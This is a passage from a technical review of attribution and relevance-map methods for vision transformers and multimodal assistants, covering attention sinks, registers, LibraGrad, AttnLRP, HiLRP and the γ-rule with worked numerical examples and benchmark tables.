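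Two studies reach opposite conclusions about whether the language model in LLaVA-1.5-7B attends to encoder sinks. Fan and colleagues write that it "largely disregards" them and forms its own, mostly in the MLP of its second layer, but they report no attention figure for the encoder sinks. Luo and colleagues found that, over 1,000 image-question pairs, an encoder sink received 1.13% of the attention on average, compared with 1.27% for a language-model sink and 0.15% for any other image token. The two kinds of sink were still distinct, because the encoder sinks had their largest values in entries 982, 2494 and 3263, which became sink entries only after training on images and text together.

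Both studies could be partly right, because encoder sinks could dominate an attention map visually while receiving little of the total attention to the image. The percentages in Luo and colleagues seem to be shares of that total, since about 570 ordinary tokens at 0.15% each already account for 87%. They count three to five encoder sinks per image, which together would get only 3% to 6%. Each sink would still appear about seven times as bright as an ordinary patch in the map.

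The studies also don't select the same tokens. Fan and colleagues select tokens with a norm above 75 at CLIP's last layer, while Luo and colleagues select tokens with a norm of at least 100. Tokens selected at the last layer may not match those that LLaVA's language model receives.

They also disagree about whether encoder sinks contain anything specific to the image. Fan and colleagues averaged the encoder sinks of each image, found a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the averages of 1,000 images, and inferred that the tokens are redundant placeholders. But as with DINOv2's outliers, tokens with nearly equal directions can still carry information about the image, and averaging hides differences between sinks in the same image.

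LLaVA-1.5-7B performs about as well without its encoder sinks, averaging 52.8 over the benchmarks of Fan and colleagues, against 52.7 with them. The model can do without these tokens, but it may still use them when they are present, and other tokens may supply the same information when they are removed. Luo and colleagues fed assistants either only the encoder sinks or only the remaining tokens. The sinks alone did well on questions about simple images that call for an overall impression, while removing them helped on questions about details in complex images. An average over many benchmarks could hide such opposite effects. However, when Luo and colleagues trained LLaVA-7B to process the two groups separately and weight them according to the question, its average on general benchmarks rose only from 56.55 to at most 56.76.

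The language model appears to make a large difference to how much attention goes to sinks. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) examined ten recent assistants in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*. They define a sink as an image token outside the object in question that receives at least 100 times its even share of the attention to the image. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same vision encoder but different language models. At the layer where sinks are strongest, sinks take 2% of the attention to the image in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B. The encoder sinks of Luo and colleagues average about 6.5 times an even share, so they wouldn't count as sinks by this definition, although individual peaks may be stronger.

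Results from Qwen3-VL also suggest that a model can have strong sinks without inheriting them from CLIP. Fan and colleagues found clusters of near-identical image tokens in LLaVA but not in Qwen3-VL, yet Zhang and colleagues measured a sink share of 66% in the 8B version of Qwen3-VL. However, the absence of such clusters doesn't rule out high-norm tokens.

Settling this would require following the same tokens through one assistant. One should select the encoder sinks at the layer the projector uses, and the language-model sinks by their entries or keys. For both, one could record the attention they receive in each layer, the size of their value contributions, and their relevance. One could also replace each encoder sink with its average over other images, which keeps the shared component and removes the image-specific part. If the answer's logit doesn't change, the model wasn't using the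 image-specific part.

### How much language-model sinks distort a map

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much attention overstates the importance of a sink. In four models where sinks were strong and every layer could attend to the whole prompt, sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention to the image but contributed only 3% to 16% of the norm of the attention output. The most-attended image token was never on the object in question.

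An image token becomes a sink in these models because its key points in the same direction as the key of the text sink, the text token that draws the most attention. When eight random image tokens were given the text sink's key, they took 91% to 97% of the attention to the image, compared with at most 9% when given a random key of the same length. The correction reduces the component of the sink's key along this direction to the median of all image keys and leaves its query and value unchanged. Most of the freed attention goes back to the text sink. After the correction, accuracy changed by at most three points, and the most-attended image token lay on the object in 16% to 72% of the images, depending on the model.

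They then tested the corrected map by using it to choose a region of the image to enlarge. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the region missed the object in 78% of the cases when chosen from the raw map and in 10% when chosen from the corrected map. This is strong evidence that sinks distort attention maps, but it doesn't measure how much they distort gradient or LRP maps, which also depend on the value vectors.

Gemma-4 shows why sinks shouldn't be deleted by default. Most of its layers attend only to nearby tokens, so question tokens often can't attend to the text sink, and a few image tokens act as sinks instead. These image tokens have value vectors of ordinary size and dominate the attention output of their layers. Removing them changed the model's output considerably and didn't clean the map, so relevance on a sink in Gemma-4 may describe the computation correctly.

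### Training an encoder with registers

Correcting the language model's keys does not remove the encoder's outliers. Darcet and colleagues remove them by training the encoder with register tokens added to its input. Each register starts as a learned vector, takes part in attention like a patch token, and is discarded at the end. One register was enough to clear the visible spots from DINOv2's attention maps, but they used four because some other tasks improved with more.

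*Vision Transformers Need Registers* reports results for object discovery with LOST, scored as the percentage of images in which LOST draws a correct box around an object. On PASCAL VOC 2007, adding registers raised the score from 35.3 to 55.4 for DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 27.1 for DeiT-III, but lowered it from 38.8 to 37.1 for OpenCLIP. OpenCLIP's score also fell on the two other datasets, including by 3.1 points on COCO. Registers eliminated the high norms in all three encoders, but this did not improve localisation in OpenCLIP, the one most similar to an assistant's encoder.

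OpenCLIP had less to gain from registers because its values are already fairly clean, so LOST can work with them. This would explain an unchanged score, but not the drop. The encoders with and without registers were trained separately, so chance differences in training may have contributed to it.

### Adding a register afterwards

An assistant's encoder usually comes already trained, and few people can afford to retrain it. Instead of retraining, Jiang and colleagues add a test-time register, a vector of zeros, to the input tokens. They then move the outliers into this register using the same intervention on register neurons that they used to move outliers between patches.

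They turned each attention map into a mask of the object and compared it with a hand-drawn mask, on 4,276 ImageNet photographs. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) measures how well the two masks overlap, and pixel accuracy is the percentage of pixels labelled correctly. The table also shows their results for object discovery. They used different checkpoints from Darcet and colleagues, so the baselines differ.

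| Test and source | Encoder | No registers | Trained registers | Test-time register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object discovery, VOC 2007, Darcet and colleagues | DINOv2 | 35.3 | 55.4 | not tested |
| Object discovery, VOC 2007, Darcet and colleagues | OpenCLIP | 38.8 | 37.1 | not tested |
| Object discovery, VOC 2007, Jiang and colleagues | DINOv2 | 32.2 | 56.2 | 53.8 |
| Object discovery, VOC 2007, Jiang and colleagues | OpenCLIP | 30.8 | not available | 30.9 |
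| Attention mask, mIoU, Jiang and colleagues | DINOv2 | 38.3 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| Attention mask, mIoU, Jiang and colleagues | OpenCLIP | 34.7 | not available | 40.0 |
| Attention mask, pixel accuracy, Jiang and colleagues | DINOv2 | 87.6 | 91.4 | 87.6 |
| Attention mask, pixel accuracy, Jiang and colleagues | OpenCLIP | 76.0 | not available | 74.2 |

For OpenCLIP, the masks overlap better with the object but mislabel more pixels. This can happen when a map covers more of the object but also more of the background. In a 100-pixel image where a dog fills 20 pixels, a mask with 4 dog pixels and 2 background pixels labels 82 pixels correctly and has an overlap of 4/22, or 18%. A mask with 16 dog pixels and 18 background pixels labels only 78 pixels correctly but has an overlap of 16/38, or 42%. The second mask may be preferable for a relevance map, even though it includes more of the background.

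By contrast, DINOv2 with trained registers had higher pixel accuracy but lower overlap than the original model. Smooth attention maps and accurate masks evidently aren't the same thing, and neither establishes that the highlighted pixels supported the output.

LLaVA-Llama-3-8B averaged 46.2 over eight benchmarks both with and without a test-time register, and no single benchmark changed by more than 0.8 points. The language model received only the patch tokens, not the register, so its performance did not depend on the outliers, as with LLaVA-1.5-7B in the pruning test. In one example, the question was about the man closest to the camera, and the map with the register showed that the model's attention was on the wrong person. As in this example, a good correction should remove the distracting spots without moving the rest of the map to where we would like it to be.

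However, two assistants with the same benchmark averages can still give different answers, and their logits are even more likely to differ. A map computed with a test-time register describes the edited assistant, so it makes sense to compare the answer token's logit in both assistants before using the map to explain the original. If the logits differ noticeably, the cleaner map describes a different calculation from the one that produced the original answer.

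### Discarding negative gradients

One can also change the attribution rule without changing the model. LeGrad (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) takes the derivative of the score with respect to every attention weight in a block. It sets negative derivatives to zero, averages over heads and queries, and combines the resulting maps from several blocks. Unlike the rule of Chefer and colleagues, it doesn't multiply the derivatives by the attention weights.

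The argument for discarding negative derivatives is that a relevance map should show only the tokens that support the answer. If more attention to a token would lower the score for "dog", that token is evidence against the answer. One might hope that discarding negative derivatives also removes sinks, since attention to a patch of sky shouldn't help the model recognise a dog.

The formula $\partial s/\partial A_{ij}=g_i\cdot v_j$ gives little reason to expect that removing negative derivatives will separate sinks from real evidence. If a sink's value $v_j$ is close to zero, its derivative is small whatever its sign. LeGrad ignores the attention weight, so it draws this sink faintly, and removing negative derivatives changes almost nothing. If the sink has gathered information about the dog, its derivative is likely to be positive and stays in the map.

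LeGrad also treats each attention weight as if it could change on its own, although the weights must sum to one. Suppose a token attends to a dog, a sink and some grass with weights 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the derivatives of the score with respect to those weights are 3, 2 and 1. All are positive, so LeGrad discards nothing and gives the sink 2/6, or a third, of the relevance. But the weighted average of the derivatives is 2.1, and the sink's is only 2, so moving attention to the sink from the other two in proportion to their weights would lower the score.

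Discarding the negative derivatives can even add noise. If a background patch has a derivative of +1 in one head and −1 in another, the average is 0, but setting the negative derivative to zero raises the average to 0.5. Across many heads, derivatives that would have cancelled leave faint positive relevance over the image, and the map no longer decomposes the score. One can measure how this step affects sinks in a given encoder by computing the map with and without the step on the same images and comparing the relevance at high-norm token positions.

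### Relevance that lands on a register

A register moves the outlier to a token outside the image, and that token can also receive relevance. The register has no relevance at the encoder's output, because the projector doesn't use it. In earlier blocks, it receives relevance wherever patch tokens attended to it and the attended value affected the answer. The conservation equation for the assistant then needs another term, $R_{\text{register}}$, for the relevance left on the register when the backward pass reaches the input.

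Much of the relevance assigned to a register may not stay there. In DINOv2, a linear classifier reached 84.5% on ImageNet from the test-time register alone, against 73.3% from a patch token near the centre, so the register collects information about the image. If the answer depends on that information, tracing relevance through the attention layers can return it to the patches that supplied it. Deleting the register from a map halfway through the encoder would lose this relevance. Suppose the register holds 20 of 100 units at that point, and 12 of them would have returned to patches in earlier layers. If the software drops all 20 and rescales the rest to 100, every patch appears 25% more relevant than it was, and the 12 units never reach the patches that supplied the register's information.

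For a trained register, the remaining 8 units belong to its learned starting vector. Like relevance on the CLS token's starting vector, they correspond to no pixels, so reporting them as a separate number is more honest than spreading them over the image.

A test-time register starts as zeros, and both gradient × input and the basic LRP rule assign no relevance to an input of zero. The register's remaining relevance goes to the activations copied into it, each of which is the highest among the patches. If the software treats the copying as part of the calculation, it sends each value's relevance back to the patch it came from, which is probably where the outlier would have formed. The bright square can then reappear in the pixel-level map even though the attention maps look clean. If the software treats the copied values as constants, their relevance doesn't reach the pixels, and the pixel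 total shrinks by that amount.

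## Noisy gradients from attention, normalisation and gating

High-norm tokens produce isolated bright squares. A pixel-level map made with gradient × input often also has speckle across the whole image, with positive and negative values side by side, and this speckle has other causes. Attention, LayerNorm and the MLP's activation function make the relevance add up to the wrong total. Separately, the derivatives of a deep network can change erratically between nearly identical inputs, which is called gradient shattering. Correcting the total is fairly easy but leaves much of the noise in place.

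### Networks that gradient × input can decompose

Many older image networks consist of weighted sums and ReLU, an activation function that passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as no ReLU switches between its two states, such a network behaves like one weighted sum plus a constant. Take

$$f(x) = 3\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)+4$$

at $x = 2$. The output is 13 and the derivative is 6, so gradient × input gives 12. The remaining 1 belongs to the constants. The −1 inside the ReLU affects the output with a derivative of 3 and accounts for −3, while the 4 counts in full, and 12 − 3 + 4 = 13.

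Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, call a function FullGrad-complete if this calculation always comes out right:

$$f(x)=\sum_k x_k\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}+\sum_i b_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_i}$$

Here the $b_i$ are the network's constants, usually called biases. The property's name comes from FullGrad, an older method that adds the relevance of the biases to the map. Every function that is locally a weighted sum plus a constant has this property, and chaining such functions or adding their outputs preserves it. Residual connections therefore preserve it too, since they are additions.

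Mehri and colleagues think this explains why gradient methods worked well on convolutional networks. It can only be part of the explanation, because a correct total doesn't prevent noise. A map that gives one pixel +50 and its neighbour −49 has the same total as a map that gives them 1 and 0.

### What goes wrong in a transformer

A transformer multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and gradient × input doubles the relevance of such products, as it did for $a\cdot b$. One input can also appear in both factors, as in $f(x)=2x\cdot 3x$. At $x=1$ the output is 6, but gradient × input gives 12. It gives twice the output at every $x$, since $x f'(x) = 12x^2 = 2f(x)$. Gradient × input would give the right relevance for either factor alone, but the derivative of the product adds the effects of $x$ through both factors.

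By Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions, if multiplying all inputs by $t$ multiplies the output by $t^k$, the relevance from gradient × input sums to $k$ times the output. A weighted sum without a constant has $k=1$, so its relevance sums to the output, as we want. The product above has $k=2$, so its relevance sums to twice the output.

LayerNorm has $k=0$. Leaving out its learned scale and shift, it computes

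$$y_i=\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the token's entries. For $x=(2,0,-2)$ the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.63, so the first output is 1.22. Doubling the inputs also doubles the standard deviation and leaves the output at 1.22. Gradient × input therefore assigns 0.20, 0 and −0.20 to the three inputs, which sum to 0. Mehri and colleagues prove that the sum approaches zero for any input as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero.

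This affects the first LayerNorm in CLIP, which acts separately on each token $z_i=E\,p_i+e_i$ after the position embedding $e_i$ is added. With plain gradients, the relevance of each token at this point sums to almost exactly zero. If the pixels of a patch have a total relevance of 0.3, its position embedding has about −0.3. The pixel total therefore doesn't measure how much of the logit came from the image.

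Most vision transformers use GELU, $x\cdot\Phi(x)$, as the MLP's activation function. It multiplies its input by a gate $\Phi(x)$ between 0 and 1. At $x=1$ the output is 0.84, but gradient × input gives 1.08. At $x=-1$ the output is −0.16, but gradient × input gives +0.08, which has the wrong sign. The error is small far from zero, where the gate is nearly constant, and is about 1% at $x=3$.

Softmax attention is also a gate. Suppose a token attends to two tokens with scores $x$ and 0 and values $x$ and 0. At $x=1$, the softmax gives the first token a weight of 0.73, so the output is 0.73, while gradient × input gives 0.93. Raising $x$ would raise both the value and the attention it gets, and the derivative counts both effects. (This little attention layer computes the same function as SiLU, an activation function that Mehri and colleagues use as their example of an incomplete gate.)

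Taking many gradients instead of one doesn't help much. Integrated gradients averages the derivatives along a path from a blank input to the actual one, which in theory gives the correct total. But when LayerNorm's input grows from zero to $(2,0,-2)$, the first output jumps to 1.22 almost immediately and stays there. Evenly spaced steps miss the jump and sample only the flat part of the path, where the derivatives add nothing to the total. Mehri and colleagues prove that for LayerNorm, any fixed number of steps fails in this way as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero.

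### Constant weights, gates and denominators

LibraGrad leaves the forward pass alone and changes how the derivative passes through these operations. Writing $[\cdot]_c$ for a quantity that keeps its value but has a derivative of zero, the corrected versions are

$$[\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt d)]_c\,V,\qquad x\odot[\Phi(x)]_c,\qquad \frac{x-\mu}{[\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}]_c}$$

In PyTorch, LibraGrad can block each of these gradients with one call to `detach()`. Some newer encoders also multiply two learned branches inside the MLP. The gradient through either branch alone accounts for the full output, so LibraGrad keeps both and halves their gradients. For $2x\cdot3x$ at $x=1$, this reduces gradient times input from 12 to 6, which matches the output.

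These rules give the correct relevance in the examples. GELU gets 0.84 at $x=1$ and −0.16 at $x=-1$, and the small attention layer gets 0.73. For LayerNorm, the three inputs receive 0.82, 0 and 0.41, which sum to 1.22. The third input has positive relevance because its value of −2 lowers the mean, which raises the first output. A transformer that uses these rules throughout is FullGrad-complete, so its relevance sums to the logit once the biases are included.

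The drawback is that the map ignores whatever determined the attention weights, even though its total relevance is correct. Suppose a dog's ear causes another token to attend to the dog's body. The body receives relevance through its value, but the ear receives none for directing the attention there.

Mehri and colleagues tested each correction on EVA2-S, a small vision transformer, by removing one at a time. They scored the maps with a deletion test, which removes the most relevant patches first and gives a higher score the faster the model loses accuracy. The score was 71.7 with all corrections and 48.0 with none. Leaving out the correction for GELU-type gates barely changed the score (71.6), probably because most of these gates were close to fully open or closed. Leaving out the one for LayerNorm lowered it to 49.9.

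Removing the corrections for both LayerNorm and attention, however, gave a score of 61.2, considerably better than removing only the LayerNorm correction. The two errors seem to partly offset each other, so correcting only one can be worse than correcting neither. This matters for software that adds rules one layer type at a time. According to Arras and colleagues, early LRP code for transformers similarly applied its rules inside attention but not in the MLP.

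### AttnLRP's answer to the same operations

AttnLRP also needs special treatment for products, gates and normalisation, and some of its rules agree with LibraGrad's. For an activation function like GELU, it uses the identity rule, which passes all relevance from the output to the single input. A constant gate does exactly the same. With AttnLRP's equal split of products, the weight $A_{ji}$ in the attention product $O=AV$ receives

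$$R_{ji}=\sum_p A_{ji}V_{ip}\,\frac{R_{jp}}{2\,O_{jp}+\varepsilon}$$

where $R_{jp}$ is the relevance that arrived at entry $p$ of token $j$'s attention output. The value $V_{ip}$ receives the same terms, summed over the tokens $j$ that attend to it.

AttnLRP then passes the weights' half of the relevance through the softmax to the attention scores, and from there to the queries and keys. If $x_i$ are the scores, $s_i$ the resulting weights and $R_i'$ the relevance that arrived at the weights, the rule is

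$$R_i=x_i\Big(R_i'-s_i\sum_j R_j'\Big)$$

In the small attention layer above, the output's relevance of 0.73 is split equally, with 0.37 going to the value and 0.37 to the weight. The softmax rule passes on only 0.10 of the weight's 0.37, so the input ends up with 0.46, exactly half of what plain gradient × input gives. Achtibat and colleagues assign the other 0.27, which reaches no input, to a hidden constant in the softmax. They argue that a softmax over $N$ scores of zero returns weights of $1/N$ rather than zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the scores. They accept this loss because earlier rules that forced the softmax to conserve all its relevance could become numerically unstable.

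The table compares the treatment of each operation. The entry for AttnLRP's LayerNorm rule follows the description by Nishankar and colleagues.

| Operation | Plain gradient × input | LibraGrad | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two branches | Twice the output | Half to each branch | Half to each branch |
| Attention | Credits weights and values in full | All to the values | Half to the values, half to the weights, with a loss in the softmax |
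| GELU | Wrong amount, sometimes wrong sign | Constant gate | Identity rule, with the same result |
| LayerNorm | Sums to zero | Constant standard deviation | Identity rule |

The two treatments of LayerNorm assign the same total relevance but can divide it differently among the inputs. In the example with $(2,0,-2)$, passing each output's relevance to the input in the same position gives all 1.22 to the first input, whereas LibraGrad gives a third of it to the third input because that input contributes to the mean.

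In practice, a large share of the relevance is lost in the softmax. In an ablation by Nishankar and colleagues, AttnLRP's softmax rule retained 0.29 of the relevance, while constant attention weights retained 0.82. Their own method, HiLRP, therefore uses constant weights. They concede that AttnLRP's rule locates objects better on ViT-B, although its conservation error is more than twice as large. On 100 images, the brightest pixel was on the object 78% of the time with AttnLRP and 70% with HiLRP. On DeiT-B, a similar model with different training, HiLRP scored 90% and AttnLRP 84%. These differences amount to eight and six images and go in opposite directions, so they don't settle which rule locates objects better. Constant weights are the better choice if the map is meant to account for the size of the logit, but they exclude by design any explanation of why a token attended where it did,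 which AttnLRP partly includes.

Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP outperformed the alternatives in their faithfulness tests, including those on vision transformers. Mehri and colleagues found less favourable results. In their deletion test on ImageNet, AttnLRP averaged 44.9 over seven models, against 30.7 for plain gradient × input and 25.4 for removing patches in random order. But AttnLRP's scores ranged from 63.5 on EVA2-S to 21.8 on FlexiViT-L, where random removal scored 19.2. On CLIP-H, the largest CLIP encoder in the test, AttnLRP scored 46.7 and random removal 28.0.

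### The γ-rule and the signs of relevance

None of these corrections stops large contributions of opposite sign from cancelling inside an ordinary weighted sum. Suppose one input contributes 10 to an output and another contributes −9, so the output is 1. If 1 unit of relevance arrives, the basic LRP rule assigns them 10 and −9. The relevance still sums to 1, but its total magnitude has grown from 1 to 19. When this happens over many layers, neighbouring pixels can end up with large values of opposite sign.

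The γ-rule reduces the effect by giving more influence to positive weights:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_i\,(w_{ji}+\gamma w_{ji}^+)}{\sum_{i'}x_{i'}\,(w_{ji'}+\gamma w_{ji'}^+)+\varepsilon}\,R_j$$

Here $w^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. Setting $\gamma=0$ gives the basic rule. With $\gamma=0.25$ and positive inputs, the contribution of 10 counts as 12.5 while the −9 stays the same, so the two inputs receive 12.5/3.5 = 3.57 and −9/3.5 = −2.57. These values still sum to 1 but are much smaller in magnitude. With $\gamma=10$, they are 1.09 and −0.09.

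But apparent noise may be evidence against the answer. If the −9 comes from a patch that makes "dog" less likely, a larger γ hides this patch along with the speckle. The remaining values then no longer show the balance of evidence for and against that the basic rule found. Nishankar and colleagues describe γ as trading sign balance for visual quality, and use 0.25 for most layers.

An implementation has to handle negative inputs separately, because the formula strengthens positive weights, which make negative contributions when the input is below zero. Let both inputs be −1 and the weights −10 and 9. The contributions are again 10 and −9, but now $\gamma=0.25$ strengthens the negative one to −11.25. The denominator becomes −1.25 and the inputs receive −8 and +9, with signs opposite to those of their contributions. Separate handling matters especially in the patch embedding, where pixels darker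 than the training average are negative after the usual normalisation.

Achtibat and colleagues observed that the noise is pronounced in vision transformers but not visible in language models, so they use the γ-rule only in the linear layers of vision transformers. For an assistant, this suggests using the γ-rule in the vision encoder and the basic rule in the language model. There is no theory for choosing γ. Nishankar and colleagues found that localisation depended on γ in every model they examined. On EfficientViT-B2, which uses a form of attention without softmax, γ also affected validity, because the total relevance grew sharply as γ approached zero. The value of γ should therefore be reported with any published map. Comparing the map with one made using a smaller γ shows how much negative relevance the rule has hidden.

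### How much a correct total improves the map

Mehri and colleagues ran the deletion test on ViT-B with 1,000 images from each of four datasets: two versions of ImageNet, a set of bone X-rays and a set of pet photographs. They recorded accuracy as they removed more and more patches, averaged it over the whole curve, and subtracted the average from 100.

LibraGrad's corrections can improve several gradient methods, including gradient × input and FullGrad+. FullGrad+ computes gradient × input at the input to every layer, then sums these maps and the relevance of the biases. In the table, each arrow points from the score with plain gradients to the score with corrected ones.

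| Method | ViT-B, four datasets | Seven other models, ImageNet | CLIP-H only, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 26.9 | 25.4 | 28.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 36.6 | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| AttnLRP | 40.6 | 44.9 | 46.7 |
| Gradient × input | 37.0 → 38.1 | 30.7 → 45.1 | 31.4 → 43.1 |
| FullGrad+ | 48.1 → 62.8 | 40.6 → 64.2 | 37.6 → 61.1 |

On ViT-B, the corrections improved FullGrad+ by 14.7 points but gradient × input by only 1.1. On the X-rays, they lowered gradient × input from 25.5 to 21.6. ViT-B was an unfavourable case, since gradient × input gained 14.4 points on average on the other models and 11.7 on CLIP-H. Without the corrections, gradient × input on CLIP-H was barely better than removing patches at random. In a separate test of how well maps match the object's outline, gradient × input on CLIP-H scored 36.8, slightly below the 37.8 of a random map, and rose to 54.2 with the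 corrections. The corrections are therefore worth applying when using gradient × input on a CLIP encoder.

Corrected gradient × input is still 18 points behind corrected FullGrad+ on CLIP-H and almost 25 behind on ViT-B. Both use the same corrected derivatives, but gradient × input takes them only at the input, after they have passed back through the whole encoder. The biases are unlikely to explain the gap, because removing them from corrected FullGrad+ on EVA2-S made it only 0.2 points worse. Most of FullGrad+'s advantage seems to come from the maps of later layers, so the ranking of patches evidently gets worse as the derivatives pass back to the input.

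The deletion test suggests that the map from a later layer is more accurate, not just neater. The test removes patches at the input, so the input-level map should have won if it had better shown where the evidence came from. This check is needed because relevance in a later layer could sit neatly on the dog even if the information originally came from elsewhere in the image.

The objection is stronger for high-norm tokens. Mehri and colleagues remove a patch by omitting its token, partly because a model may still use a blacked-out patch as scratch space. A map therefore scores better for highlighting such a token even if the patch's pixels were irrelevant. The test also removes whole patches, so it can't show whether the detail within a patch is right, and that detail is the main reason for making a pixel-level map.

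FullGrad+ also does not decompose the score. Each layer's map is meant to account for the same logit, so adding the maps counts the logit many times. The summed map can rank patches well, but a value of 0.3 no longer means 0.3 of the logit.

### Leaving out the first layers

If relevance deteriorates in the early layers, one can stop before it gets there. Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, proposed this for any attribution method $A$. Their method, also called SkipPLUS, treats the part of the network from layer $l$ onwards as a model of its own, $f_l$, with the tokens $x_l$ as its input, and adds up the maps of all such models in the second half:

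$$\sum_{l=m}^{L-1}A(f_l)(x_l),\qquad m=\lceil L/2\rceil$$

For a network with 24 layers, numbered from 0, the sum runs from layer 12 to layer 23. A variant called PLUS starts at layer 0.

The idea came from DecompX, a method that follows each token's contribution forwards through the network. Its maps were noisy when it started in the first layers and much cleaner when it started later. DecompX doesn't rely on backpropagated gradients, so gradient shattering is unlikely to be the only cause of noise in early layers. Contributions that cancel out, as in the γ-rule example, could affect both kinds of method. The researchers dropped the early layers from the sum one by one and found two good starting points, the first layer and the middle layer.

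The researchers tested three image classifiers: EVA Large with patches of 14 × 14 pixels, ViT-B with patches of 8 × 8, and a ViT-B trained on bone X-rays. They used 5,000 ImageNet images and 2,000 X-rays, and the maps explained the score of the correct label, even when the model predicted another. They deleted patches, inserted patches into an empty image in order of relevance, and compared the maps with object outlines. DecompX with SkipPLUS did best in every test except insertion on EVA Large, where PLUS with an attention-weighted form of gradient × input came first. Ordinary gradient × input with SkipPLUS was also among the best methods. For methods that didn't benefit, the change usually made results only slightly worse.

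Using the middle layer is only a rule of thumb. *FocusViT* (2026) chooses the layers adaptively and reports better faithfulness than existing methods. Because faithfulness scores guide that choice, good results on similar tests are to be expected, and an improvement on a different kind of test would be more convincing.

SkipPLUS can't produce a pixel-level map because it doesn't trace relevance back through the patch embedding. It also doesn't avoid high-norm tokens. In CLIP ViT-L, these tokens form around the middle of the network, so nearly every map in the sum comes from a layer that already has them. If one of them is over the sky, the relevance assigned to it stays at that position. SkipPLUS is therefore better for identifying which regions mattered than for finding which pixels the evidence came from.

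### When a rule silently fails to apply

All these corrections depend on software that applies the right rule to every layer, and a mistake can be invisible in the relevance map. HiLRP tries to reduce such mistakes by sorting all operations of a vision transformer into four types. It applies the γ-rule to linear maps. In a product of two computed quantities, it treats one factor as constant and assigns all the relevance to the other. For normalisations and gating, it treats the denominator or the gate as constant. Operations that only rearrange numbers pass relevance along unchanged. If each step conserves relevance, so does any sequence of steps, and a new architecture needs a new rule only if it contains a fifth type of operation.

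The software attaches these rules to classes of layers, such as LayerNorm. Nishankar and colleagues found that timm, a widely used library of vision models, defines its own variants of normalisation layers, which run their own code and bypass a rule attached to the general class. The relevance of each token then sums to exactly zero at that layer, as in the example with $(2,0,-2)$, and the program reports no error.

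The damage can be large, as in the five vision transformers on which the straightforward extension of AttnLRP failed. The software used plain gradients wherever a rule was missing. The table gives the percentage of 100 images in which the brightest pixel was on the object, and the ratio of total relevance at the input to the logit. This ratio should be 1.

| Model | AttnLRP with missing rules: brightest pixel on object | Total relevance | HiLRP: brightest pixel on object | Total relevance |
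|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 98% | 3.08 | 96% | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 80% | 0.00 | 98% | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 84% | 0.00 | 96% | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 93% | 0.00 | 97% | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 89% | 0.00 | 96% | 0.16 |

A map can sum to zero and still have its largest value in the right place, as the toy example shows. Plain gradients assigned 0.20, 0 and −0.20 to the three inputs, so the first input had the largest value, as it does with LibraGrad. On Swin-B, the map with three times too much relevance located the object slightly more often than HiLRP's map did.

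HiLRP's own totals are well below 1. Nishankar and colleagues claim exact conservation only for tokens and attribute the shortfall at the pixels to the γ-rule in the patch embedding and in early convolutional layers. On EfficientViT-B1, pixel relevance sums to just 13% of the logit. Such a map may still rank the pixels correctly, but its values are too small to read as shares of the logit, and scaling them up would assume that the missing relevance was distributed like the rest. The encoders in the table differ from CLIP's, so CLIP's shortfall could be larger or smaller.

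HiLRP checks every normalisation layer before it computes a map, and stops if one runs without its propagation rule. It also records the total relevance at several depths, which shows where relevance starts to be lost or inflated. In CLIP, the LayerNorm directly after the position embeddings is easy to miss because the original vision transformer doesn't have it. Comparing the total relevance just before and after that layer would reveal the mistake.

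Another approach is to attach the rules to elementary operations such as additions and matrix products, which stay the same whatever a library calls its layers. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) provides rules for 47 operations. These covered 99.92% of the 31,465 computation steps in 15 architectures, and on ViT-B/16 the maps scored about as well as those of specialised LRP software. The totals still need checking, because the uncovered 0.08% is about 25 steps, and one normalisation among them would be enough to cause the failure described above.

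### Maps of CLIP's caption similarity

Nishankar and colleagues also applied HiLRP to CLIP ViT-B/16 to explain the similarity between an image and a caption. This score is the cosine of the angle between the image and caption vectors, so the length of the image vector doesn't affect it. As with LayerNorm, the relevance would therefore sum to zero unless the denominator were treated as a constant.

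Nishankar and colleagues compared a matching caption with "a photo of a car" for three images. The similarities were 0.33 for the matching caption and 0.20 for the car caption with a koala, 0.32 and 0.19 with a panda, and 0.31 and 0.20 with an owl. With the matching caption, more of the positive relevance was on the animal. They present the maps as illustrations and make no claim about localisation, because CLIP's relevance was spread widely over the image. The higher similarities show that CLIP recognised the animals, but they don't measure the quality of the maps.

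The koala image scores 0.20 even with a caption about a car, so much of the relevance in a map of the full 0.33 koala score has little to do with koalas. With fixed rules, the backward pass is linear in the score, so subtracting the car map from the koala map gives a map of the 0.13 difference. The same subtraction works for an assistant, using the logits of two competing answers, such as "koala" and "bear", at the same text position.

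## Position embeddings: relevance that belongs to a place

CLIP's position embeddings are the same for every image, and they affect relevance maps in two ways. Some of the position signal remains in the encoder's output, where it forms patterns that stay in the same place from image to image. The embeddings also receive relevance, which belongs to a grid cell rather than to any pixel in it.

### Fixed patterns in the encoder's output

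Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Denoising Vision Transformers*, found grid-like patterns in the patch tokens of several encoders, including small ones without extreme norms, so the patterns are a different kind of artifact from high-norm tokens. When they fed DINOv2 only the position embeddings, with zeros in place of the patches, the output looked much like the pattern in the features of a cat photograph. A DINOv2 model trained without position embeddings had smooth feature maps. In a video, the patterns stayed in roughly the same place while the scene changed.

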